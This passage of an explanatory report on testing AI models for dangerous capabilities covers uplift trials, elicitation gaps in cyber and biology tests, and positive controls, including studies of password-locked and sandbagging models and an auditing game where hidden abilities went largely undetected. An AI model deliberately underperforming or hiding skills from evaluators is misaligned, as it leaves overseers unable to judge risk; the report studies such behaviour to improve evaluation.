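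Only the upper limit matters for a safety decision, because there is no need to guard against a model that makes novices worse at producing viruses. The last column of the table above is in effect this test. If Hong and colleagues had set the limit at a tripling in advance, they could have claimed that the uplift was smaller than that, because a tripling would produce a result this low slightly less than 5% of the time. They could not have claimed that it was smaller than a doubling. The limit has to be set in advance because otherwise researchers could choose whichever one the data supported.

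Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers design uplift studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, for example a fivefold effect. They argue that these studies should reverse behavioural science's usual priority of avoiding false alarms over missed effects, because overlooking a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. The laboratory trial was large enough by that standard, with about a 99% chance of detecting a fivefold effect on the core tasks.

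Deciding whether 5 is the right limit is much harder than deciding how many people to recruit. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If they are right, a fivefold uplift is very serious, and a smaller one could still add an unacceptable risk. Someone who thinks it would add such a risk would need a limit closer to 2, and for them the trial is inconclusive.

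The largest possible ratio also depends on the baseline. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the internet group managed to grow cells, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8, and the study could not have found a fivefold effect on that task. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noticed a similar problem in Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4. The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%. If nobody in the control group succeeds, a single success with a model makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, although a single success could also be luck. Reporting the two success rates as well as the ratio avoids most of these problems.

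### Is a null result in the laboratory better evidence than a high score on a test?

By the time of the trial, models were doing very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But novices who could use o3 and its rivals for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the core tasks. People who think the written tests exaggerate the danger can reasonably give the trial more weight, because it measured what novices did with real cells and equipment.

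Ho and Berg explain the preference by arguing that a low score on a written test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous, because such tests leave out most of the complications of real work. One complication is somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that novices needed to see how things are done.

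The type of task seems to make a large difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, on eight sets of biology problems done at a computer, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is almost exactly the high end of the interval for the core laboratory tasks. The results do not conflict, because one study measured accuracy and the other measured completion. Models can help greatly with the intellectual part of a job while finishing it still depends on the practical part.

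But even a realistic trial shows only what happens with the people and conditions it includes. Zhang also found that models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since users with better training or tools might have done more. Ho and Berg point out that laboratory trials can err in either direction. Supplying the equipment removes an obstacle a real attacker would face, but a trial of a few weeks leaves out the time and determination an attacker might bring.

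The trial is also less reassuring if the missing skills are easy to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people often lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial gives this view mixed support. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but very few people completed the whole sequence.

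A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on the step in molecular cloning where people choose which pieces of DNA to join, which requires reading sequences but no manual skill. In the original analysis, the difficulty seemed to be in the hands-on lab work, because 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task.

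Many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had used the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did, compared with 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate the novices' manual skills, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Still, if bad advice caused much of the failure, the null result partly reflects the limits of mid-2025 models, and a trial with newer ones could find a larger effect.

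## How much do results change when testers try harder?

Like the novices in the uplift studies, testers may get less out of a model than is possible. They may word the prompt badly, leave out a useful tool or stop the run too soon. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got out of a model and what greater effort or skill gets out of it. Researchers measure it by testing the same model in different ways and comparing the scores.

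### From 5% to 100% with the same model

The best-known case began in 2024, when Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In its buffer-overflow tests, a program copies its input into a block of memory that is too small. The model has to write an input that overflows the block and makes the program print a score it could not otherwise reach. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on these tests. Meta concluded that language models were not likely to disrupt cyber exploitation "in their present states".

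Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought that Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. In Meta's tests, the model received the program's whole source code and had to reply with a single string, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. They built a scaffold, Naptime, that let a model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Naptime checked each answer automatically and gave the model up to 16 steps per attempt.

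Four models took the same tests with Meta's prompt and with Naptime. The table gives their average scores. Where a model had 20 attempts at each test, the average uses its best attempt on each.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
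| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo needed only ten attempts to reach 1.00. Barnett and Thiergart describe 5%, 71% and 100% as the shares of vulnerabilities that the model exploited, but these figures are average scores and can include half marks. A model could earn 0.50 by sending an input whose length fell within a certain four-byte range, which sometimes happened by chance. Every success that Glazunov and Brand saw with Meta's prompt was of this kind. Testers who used that prompt and counted only complete exploits would therefore have reported no successes for GPT-4 Turbo after 20 attempts at each test, although the same model could pass them all with Naptime.

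Trying harder does not always raise a low score by much. The Naptime scaffold barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's results. A model has to combine several tool calls correctly to benefit from it, and Glazunov and Brand thought smaller models could not do this reliably.

The new scores did not show that GPT-4 Turbo was a dangerous attacker. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach in the same way, whereas much of real security research is finding where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed to improve substantially before they would affect researchers' daily work. Later that year, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. That is better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark score, though the team had developed the scaffold further in the meantime.

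### Prompts, tools, attempts and further training

Testers can improve the prompt, the tools or the model's training, or they can allow more attempts or a larger computing budget. Each makes a test more sensitive in a different way, so a lot of one may not make up for too little of another.

A poor prompt lowers sensitivity because the model may never attempt the task the testers intended. Meta's prompt did not tell the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability, and at first neither did Naptime's. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. People who work alongside a model can hold it back in the same way. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live capture-the-flag contest, in which players look for a hidden string of text by decoding files or breaking into programs.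 The players' ineffective prompts and failure to provide context often limited the number of challenges solved more than the model's reasoning did.

Tools raise the success rate of each attempt, because the model can check its work and correct near misses. If the model lacks a tool that the task requires, the success rate is zero and repetition won't help. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe this happening at their own organisation, Palisade Research. In a March 2025 contest, Palisade's agent, based on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, solved 19 of 20 challenges. A week later, in a larger contest, its Claude Code agent solved only 5 of 62. About two-thirds of those challenges required a connection to other machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to handle. An outside team's agent solved 20 in the same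 contest. The missing connection probably does not explain the whole difference, since about 20 challenges did not need one.

Extra attempts help only if the model already has some chance of success, and they help more when the model learns whether its answers are right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, later submissions added 25 percentage points to the solve rate when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. Attackers often get this feedback automatically in cyberattacks but not in biology, so testers may underestimate cyber abilities if they withhold it and overestimate biological ones if they supply it.

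Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that no prompt triggers, because it changes the model's weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied eleven models that researchers had trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning recovers such hidden skills, while additive activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals, fails. The paper's new method, which resets one of those signals to the value it has when the model performs honestly, recovered 94% to 101% of the lost score, about as much as fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a method can fail completely on a model that has the skill, but it does not show how much fine-tuning would add to an ordinary model, because these models were trained to underperform.

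### Do better scaffolds still matter?

Meta's tests were an easy baseline to beat because they didn't let the model use tools or reason. Testers have since improved. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart also thought future models might depend less on scaffolds, because developers would train them directly for long tasks, but they called this very uncertain.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives some support to that prediction. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes skilled people. METR usually runs models in simple general-purpose scaffolds, such as ReAct, which just repeats a loop in which the model acts and sees the result. It found no statistically significant difference in time horizon when it instead used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, products that their makers have tuned to their own models.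 METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%.

The products may have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively, and these tests had no user to respond. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished by offering more help. METR's scoring program also marked some correct answers as failures because they contained spaces or line breaks. The tester discovered this by reading transcripts of tasks on which the products had done unusually badly, and then rescored the runs.

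Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in an online analysis of a public leaderboard that tests 18 models in more than one scaffold. After allowing for cost and the difficulty of each benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. In the strongest cases, a scaffold made for the task reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, so a team with a fixed budget could afford about a hundred times as many attempts. On one benchmark, however, changing the scaffold helped some models and harmed others. Most of the differences were also measured against a single general-purpose scaffold, and they would look larger if that scaffold was weak.

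Once a scaffold lets a model run programs, read the output and keep track of its progress through a long task, further refinements seem to add little, at least on METR's software tasks. But a scaffold that lacks something the task needs can hide most of a model's ability, as Palisade's did.

One precaution is to let outsiders build their own scaffolds, so Petrov and Volkov offered $7,500 in prizes across two contests. They set the first contest's difficulty so that an older Palisade agent would solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven entrants solved 19. One of those four was a team that had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, and another was a person who had spent 17. The challenges were evidently too easy to show what difference the extra hours had made.

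Bounty results also depend on who enters. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI, and none accepted, although one company joined without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov mention that one team's five weeks of work on InterCode-CTF, a popular set of hacking puzzles, raised the success rate from a previously reported 40% to 92% with GPT-4o.

### Larger computing budgets

On cyber tasks, a model's token budget now seems to matter more than how refined its scaffold is. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models kept improving at 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

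AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expresses this as task length. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models could do cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability. At 50 million, the figure was about 14 hours. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, so work lasting a week would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and severe harms often require long tasks. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, The Last Ones, with fewer than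 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 20 million, it would presumably have reported a null result even for the checkpoint of Mythos Preview that succeeded six times in ten.

Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five other sets of tasks. The table compares the typical published budget with the largest they tried and gives the average gain across models.

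| Test set | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
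| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages for the academic and mathematical questions hide large differences between models. The gains in software are small partly because testers already allow large budgets. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the two software sets by about 25%. METR found that its result for Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed when METR raised the budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million.

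Scaffolds still matter when token budgets are large. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a run of 50 million tokens works only if the scaffold includes compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. Without compaction, the same models would probably have stopped improving much earlier. AISI could not precisely separate the models' contribution to the gain from the scaffold's.

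### Reading the effort curve

Testers can learn more from a null result if they plot success against effort. When effort is measured in tokens, this takes no extra runs. They run the model with a high token limit, record how many tokens each successful attempt used before succeeding, and plot the share of attempts that succeeded within each budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the same method would achieve with more tokens.

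In an illustrative figure from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Ten attempts at the small budget would all fail about 60% of the time, so the test has a sensitivity of 0.40. Ten attempts at the large budget would all fail only 3% of the time, for a sensitivity of 0.97. If testers initially thought there was a 30% chance that the model had this ability, ten failures should lower their estimate to about 20% at the small budget and about 1% at the large one. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, the rate falls to zero at just over 1 million tokens. With any smaller budget, testers could run a thousand attempts and learn nothing about what the model could do with 50 million.

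When a model never succeeds at a test, its success rate is zero at every budget, whether it lacks the ability or has not reached the budget at which successes begin. To distinguish these cases, testers need a second measure, such as the number of steps completed on The Last Ones or results on easier tasks of the same kind. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models they compared on The Last Ones, stopped gaining steps before the limit of 100 million tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still gaining steps at the token limit, so their failure to finish is weaker evidence that they lack the ability.

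McFadyen and colleagues treat a model's score as levelled off when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, none of the ten models they examined on AISI's shorter cyber tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A flat curve is stronger evidence of absence than a rising one, but only for the method that produced it. Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from another group of Meta's tests, which involve crashing a program by corrupting its memory. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.32 after 10 attempts and still 0.32 after 20. With Naptime, it reached 0.55 after 20. A curve may also flatten because of a limit on the number of steps, a timeout or poor handling of long records. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the permitted steps, Gemini 1.5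 Pro's score with Naptime rose from about 0.6 to 0.76.

Even on HealthBench, where more tokens hardly helped, the share of runs with a good answer rose by 14 percentage points when models could submit several answers. That figure is based on the best answer from each run. The models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who couldn't tell which answer was best would gain less.

Scores can also stay flat and then rise abruptly as testers try harder. In the password experiments, Le and colleagues found that as they strengthened their adjustment, the score stayed where it was when the skill was hidden, until the adjustment crossed a threshold and the skill appeared. A tester who stopped just short of the threshold would have seen no improvement.

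### How much effort is enough?

Testing one task many times is less expensive than it seems. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At the average price, the 299 failures needed to show that a success rate is below 1% would cost about $3,000 for one task. Testing becomes expensive when this is repeated for many tasks and models.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point is sensible for measuring ordinary usefulness but less suitable for measuring danger, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to spend much more. The method also doesn't work when no attempt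 succeeds, because the cost per success is then undefined.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) treats how much effort testers should put into elicitation as an open question. A common answer is that they should match the attacker. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, requires testers to scale their effort to the resources available to the relevant attackers, and lists fine-tuning and multi-agent systems among the methods. The assessment scores this part of the policy at 75% and asks for more detail on the attackers' assumed resources and on how much computing power the testers would use for fine-tuning. Until a developer states those amounts, readers can't check whether its testers matched the attackers.

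### Why a null result ages

Testing effort that was enough at release may not be enough later. Even if the model's weights don't change, people may invent better scaffolds, share prompts that work and learn to manage longer runs. Tokens also tend to get cheaper, as AISI points out, so a criminal group may become able to afford an attack that once cost too much.

In the earlier example with a 30% prior, after the null result there was about a 1% chance that the model had the capability in a form the testers' procedure could find, and about a 12% chance that it had a form only an untried method would reveal. If attackers know only the testers' methods, there is about a 1% chance that they could use the capability on release day. If there is an even chance that somebody publishes the missing method within two years, the chance that attackers could use the capability by then is about 7%, although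 neither the model nor the test result has changed.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a technique discovered later may show that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. If people can use the model only through the developer's service, the developer can test it again with the new technique and add safeguards. The developer cannot add them to copies of a model whose weights are already public.

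### Old models and light testing in academic papers

Null results also mislead when readers apply them to newer models. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, measures how often academic papers could lead readers to make this mistake. Its September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. It ranks the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale with GPT-5 at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested and best models was widening by about 4 points a year.

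Most papers do not give the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it for many of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the lag or researchers who record dates tend to choose newer models.

The papers also include little information about elicitation. Only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, report whether the researchers turned this feature on. Small losses from weak settings can add up. If nine settings each retain 90% of a model's performance and the losses are independent, only 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this as a simplified illustration, since in practice the settings interact and a strength in one can compensate for a weakness in another.

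Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A hospital manager who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be reading about a small, cheap model that answered from a single prompt. The audit does not cover tests for dangerous capabilities, and government institutes usually get early access to the newest models. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not know how many of the reported failures would become successes with a current model and good elicitation.

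## How can testers find out how good they are at finding a capability?

An elicitation gap shows up only after somebody elicits more capability from the model, which may be long after its release. To learn earlier how much their procedure misses, testers need a positive control, which is a model they already know has the capability. They run their usual procedure on it and see whether they find the capability. Medical laboratories similarly include a sample known to contain the virus in each batch of tests. If that sample tests negative, the laboratory can't rely on the other negative results in the batch.

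Testers can estimate their sensitivity, *q*, as the share of controls in which they find the capability. Without this estimate, nobody can tell how far a null result should lower the odds that the capability is present. The estimate holds only for the conditions of the check. Kaur points out that the rate at which testers elicit something depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model. If testers try out a scaffold on a control and then halve the token budget for the real test, their estimate of *q* no longer applies.

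Testers seldom have a model with a dangerous capability to practise on, so researchers make controls by taking a model with a harmless skill, such as programming, and hiding the skill.

### Hiding a skill behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They fine-tuned a model that was good at a task on two sets of examples. One set paired ordinary prompts with answers from a much weaker model, and the other paired prompts containing a password with good answers. The fine-tuned model then answered about as badly as the weaker one unless the prompt contained the password. In the programming task, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with about a billion.

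The experimenters can type the password to confirm that the skill is still there and to measure how much there is to find. They then try to recover the skill without the password, as outside testers would have to. Greenblatt and colleagues did this for writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning took surprisingly few demonstrations, meaning examples of correct answers. When answers were long, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model little and is easy to memorise. Training on demonstrations from one area, such as mathematics, also tended to unlock skills in others, such as programming, even when each area had its own password.

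Recovery was poorer in two situations. On the code-explanation task, the model never scored as high as it did with the password, probably because it could not imitate the reference explanations well. Demonstrations from a mediocre model, Llama 7B, raised scores above Llama's own but usually left them well below the hidden level, no matter how many demonstrations the experimenters used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this second result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

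Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and needs no demonstrations, was also less reliable. In one version, the experimenters had the model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the model's skill in programming and code explanation. But this kind of training can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. When the locked model imitated one that was very bad at mathematics, it hardly ever gave good answers, and when it imitated random text, the training achieved nothing.

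In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed completely on some deliberately locked models, although fine-tuning on correct examples soon recovered the ability. They also recommend running the same training on an unlocked model, because without this comparison a flat score may mean only that the training was broken. Testers who report that they fine-tuned a model and saw no improvement could make the same check.

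### The best method changes with the model

If one method always worked best, testers could adopt it and would need no controls of their own. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on four open models prompted to answer wrongly. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply to commit it to the right answer. Adding random noise to the weights is meant to disrupt the model's hiding of a skill more than the skill itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a general-knowledge test, where guessing scores about 25%.

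| Model | No elicitation | Prefilling | Five solved examples in the prompt | Noise | Fine-tuning on four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 31 | 16 | 33 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 68 | 73 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 42 | 51 | 46 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 28 | 20 | 41 | 74 |

A team that had checked its methods only on Mistral would have dropped solved examples, which lowered the score there, and so missed the best method for Qwen. Which method works best also depends on how the skill is hidden. In two password-locked Mistral models, prefilling and solved examples produced scores of 50% to 58%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached only 18% to 39%. But Greenblatt and colleagues had found fine-tuning very effective on their own locked models.

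Even the same method on the same model gave different results from run to run. Five runs of full fine-tuning on Qwen, each with four examples, averaged 77% on a set of school science questions, with a standard deviation of 32 points. A team that did only one run might have concluded that the model knew very little. The results varied less when the runs used more examples.

Niyigaba and colleagues ran this comparison to promote their own method, which adjusts a few components inside the model and beat the others in most cases. Researchers comparing their own method with others may tune the others less carefully, although this team tuned every method on the same 400 questions. The variation between models would be hard to explain by favouritism, because it appears even among the rival methods.

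### An easy control flatters the testers

Testers who try their methods only on a model that is easy to unlock learn little about whether they could find a better-hidden capability. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that search computer code for security flaws but don't report the ones that a weaker reviewer would miss. The researchers applied seven elicitation methods to a password-locked model, to another built to be harder to unlock and, for comparison, to the original model, which was hiding nothing. The table gives the percentage of hard flaws that each model reported.

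| Method | Password-locked model | Harder control | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.7 | 0.0 | 71.2 |
| One solved example in the prompt | 13.7 | 0.0 | 81.0 |
| Noise in the weights | 3.3 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| Ten rounds of questioning by another model | 39.2 | 0.0 | 76.5 |
| Training on unrelated chat | 31.4 | 3.3 | 32.0 |
| Training on unrelated chat in the style of a pirate | 41.8 | 2.6 | 29.4 |
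| Training on a weaker model's answers | 61.4 | 7.8 | 23.5 |

If testers count the capability as found once the model reports a third of the hard flaws, three of the seven methods find it in the password-locked model and none finds it in the harder control. Finke and colleagues conclude that if a few rounds of prompting can unlock a control, a method's success on it is weak evidence that the method would work on a more capable model.

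The last column also shows that some kinds of fine-tuning can damage the skill testers are looking for. Training on unrelated chat cut the original model's rate from 71% to 32%, and training on a weaker model's answers cut it to 24%. If testers then fail to find the skill, their own training may be the cause. They could detect this damage by running the method on a model that hides nothing.

The harder control may be harder than anything testers will meet, because Finke and colleagues built it knowing most of the methods it would face. But after eight times the usual amount of training on unrelated chat, it reported 40% of the hard flaws, about as many as the original model did after the usual amount. Testers don't know whether a real model resembles the easy control, the hard one or neither, so a *q* from one kind of control applies only to that kind.

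### When one team hides and another searches

In all these experiments, the people trying to recover the skill knew that it was there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, removed that advantage. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. The other three hid nothing, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were hiding abilities, and on which tests.

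The searchers spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, and they classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three models that weren't hiding abilities. The only model they judged fit for release, Cedar, was hiding its abilities on many of the tests.

Prompting misled the searchers most. They even tried Bible verses, and seemingly irrelevant prompts raised the scores of some models that were hiding nothing at least as much as those of the models that were hiding something. The searchers' probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal signals, did point to Cedar on many tests, but the searchers did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

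The team then had another 80 hours, in which they were allowed to fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example raised its scores sharply, and the team identified it correctly. The other hiding model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles. The team misjudged it because they ran out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. They finished with two of the five models right. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one worked example would have raised its score on the puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

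Fine-tuning on an example could have exposed both hiding models, but the team that had this method exposed only one with it. A list of the team's methods would therefore have overstated its sensitivity, which also depends on the hours available and on which results people believe. A developer that measures *q* with its best engineers over a month should not apply that figure to a null result that two people produced in a week before launch.

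Most testers of dangerous capabilities have an easier task than the searchers did, because they only need to find out what a model can do, not whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues suggest that recovering an ability may be more practical than detecting that a model has concealed it. But training can add ability as well as recover it. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, much less than the worked example did. At noughts and crosses, most of the models became almost unbeatable after one example, because the opponent always replied in the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Whether training revealed the skill or taught it doesn't affect the risk if attackers could fine-tune the model too, but if they couldn't, testers may overestimate what those attackers would get from it.

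### What finding eight out of ten is worth

Suppose a team tries its procedure on ten controls and finds the capability in eight. Its estimated *q* is 0.8, so a null result on a new model multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.2 (assuming false positives are negligible). With the 30% prior used earlier, the probability falls to about 8%.

However, ten controls are a small sample. At 95% confidence, eight successes in ten are compatible with any *q* from about 0.44 to 0.97. The likelihood ratio of the null result could therefore be from about 0.56 to 0.03, and the probability that the model is capable could be from 19% to 1%.

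A Bayesian update depends only on the average *q*, as in the example of the faulty scaffold, so testers don't have to carry the whole interval through the calculation. If every value of *q* seemed equally likely before the controls, the average after eight successes in ten is 9/12, or 0.75. The null result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers the 30% prior to just under 10%. Uncertainty about *q* adds a couple of percentage points here, but it matters much more when a decision requires a very small likelihood ratio.

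In the earlier release decision, the prior probability that the capability was present was 30%, and wrongly releasing a model was 100 times as bad as delaying one needlessly. A null result was then enough to justify release only if *q* was at least about 0.98. The table shows what a perfect record on the controls would establish about *q*.

| Controls, all found | Lowest *q* at 95% confidence (one-sided) | Average *q*, if all values were equally likely at first |
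|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 41 | 0.93 | 0.977 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.984 |
| 149 | 0.98 | 0.993 |

Even on the more generous Bayesian calculation, the team would need about 40 controls with no misses. The auditing game had two hiding models, and the searchers identified one of them in each round. That result is compatible with almost any sensitivity, from about 1% to 99%, so Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from their work.

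The controls also have to differ from one another. Ten copies of the same model with the same kind of lock will probably all unlock or all stay locked, so testers learn little more from them than from one. The researchers list as a limitation that both hiding models in the final game came from the same Llama model. A better set would vary the base model, the skill, and the way it is hidden, and would include some models that lack the skill, to measure false positives. It would cost much more than ten copies, and I/O-heavy tasks that take a model hours would make it even more expensive.

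### When another team gets more from the same model

Testers sometimes get a positive control without having to build one, when a second team finds a capability in a model that the first team missed. Glazunov and Brand got GPT-4 Turbo to pass all of Meta's buffer-overflow tests with a scaffold that included a debugger, which made the model a positive control for those tests. Meta's own prompt had never gotten a complete exploit from the model, so the prompt's sensitivity on this control was close to zero.

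Neither of those teams had built the model. Its developer might do better than outsiders, as Schiefer said of Anthropic's models. But METR's general-purpose scaffolds did about as well on METR's software tasks as the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. Outsiders may have the skill but lack access or time, and a developer's *q* can't be worked out from its familiarity with a model.

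Comparing two teams' results is informative only if someone works out why they differ. If one team got a weaker result because it lacked a tool, it can add the tool and run the test again. If the difference arose because the other team's scorer was too lenient, the first team didn't miss anything. Differences can also be due to luck, as the five fine-tuning runs on Qwen show, so both teams need to repeat their runs before either claims to be the better tester.

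### Real capabilities may be harder to find than hidden ones

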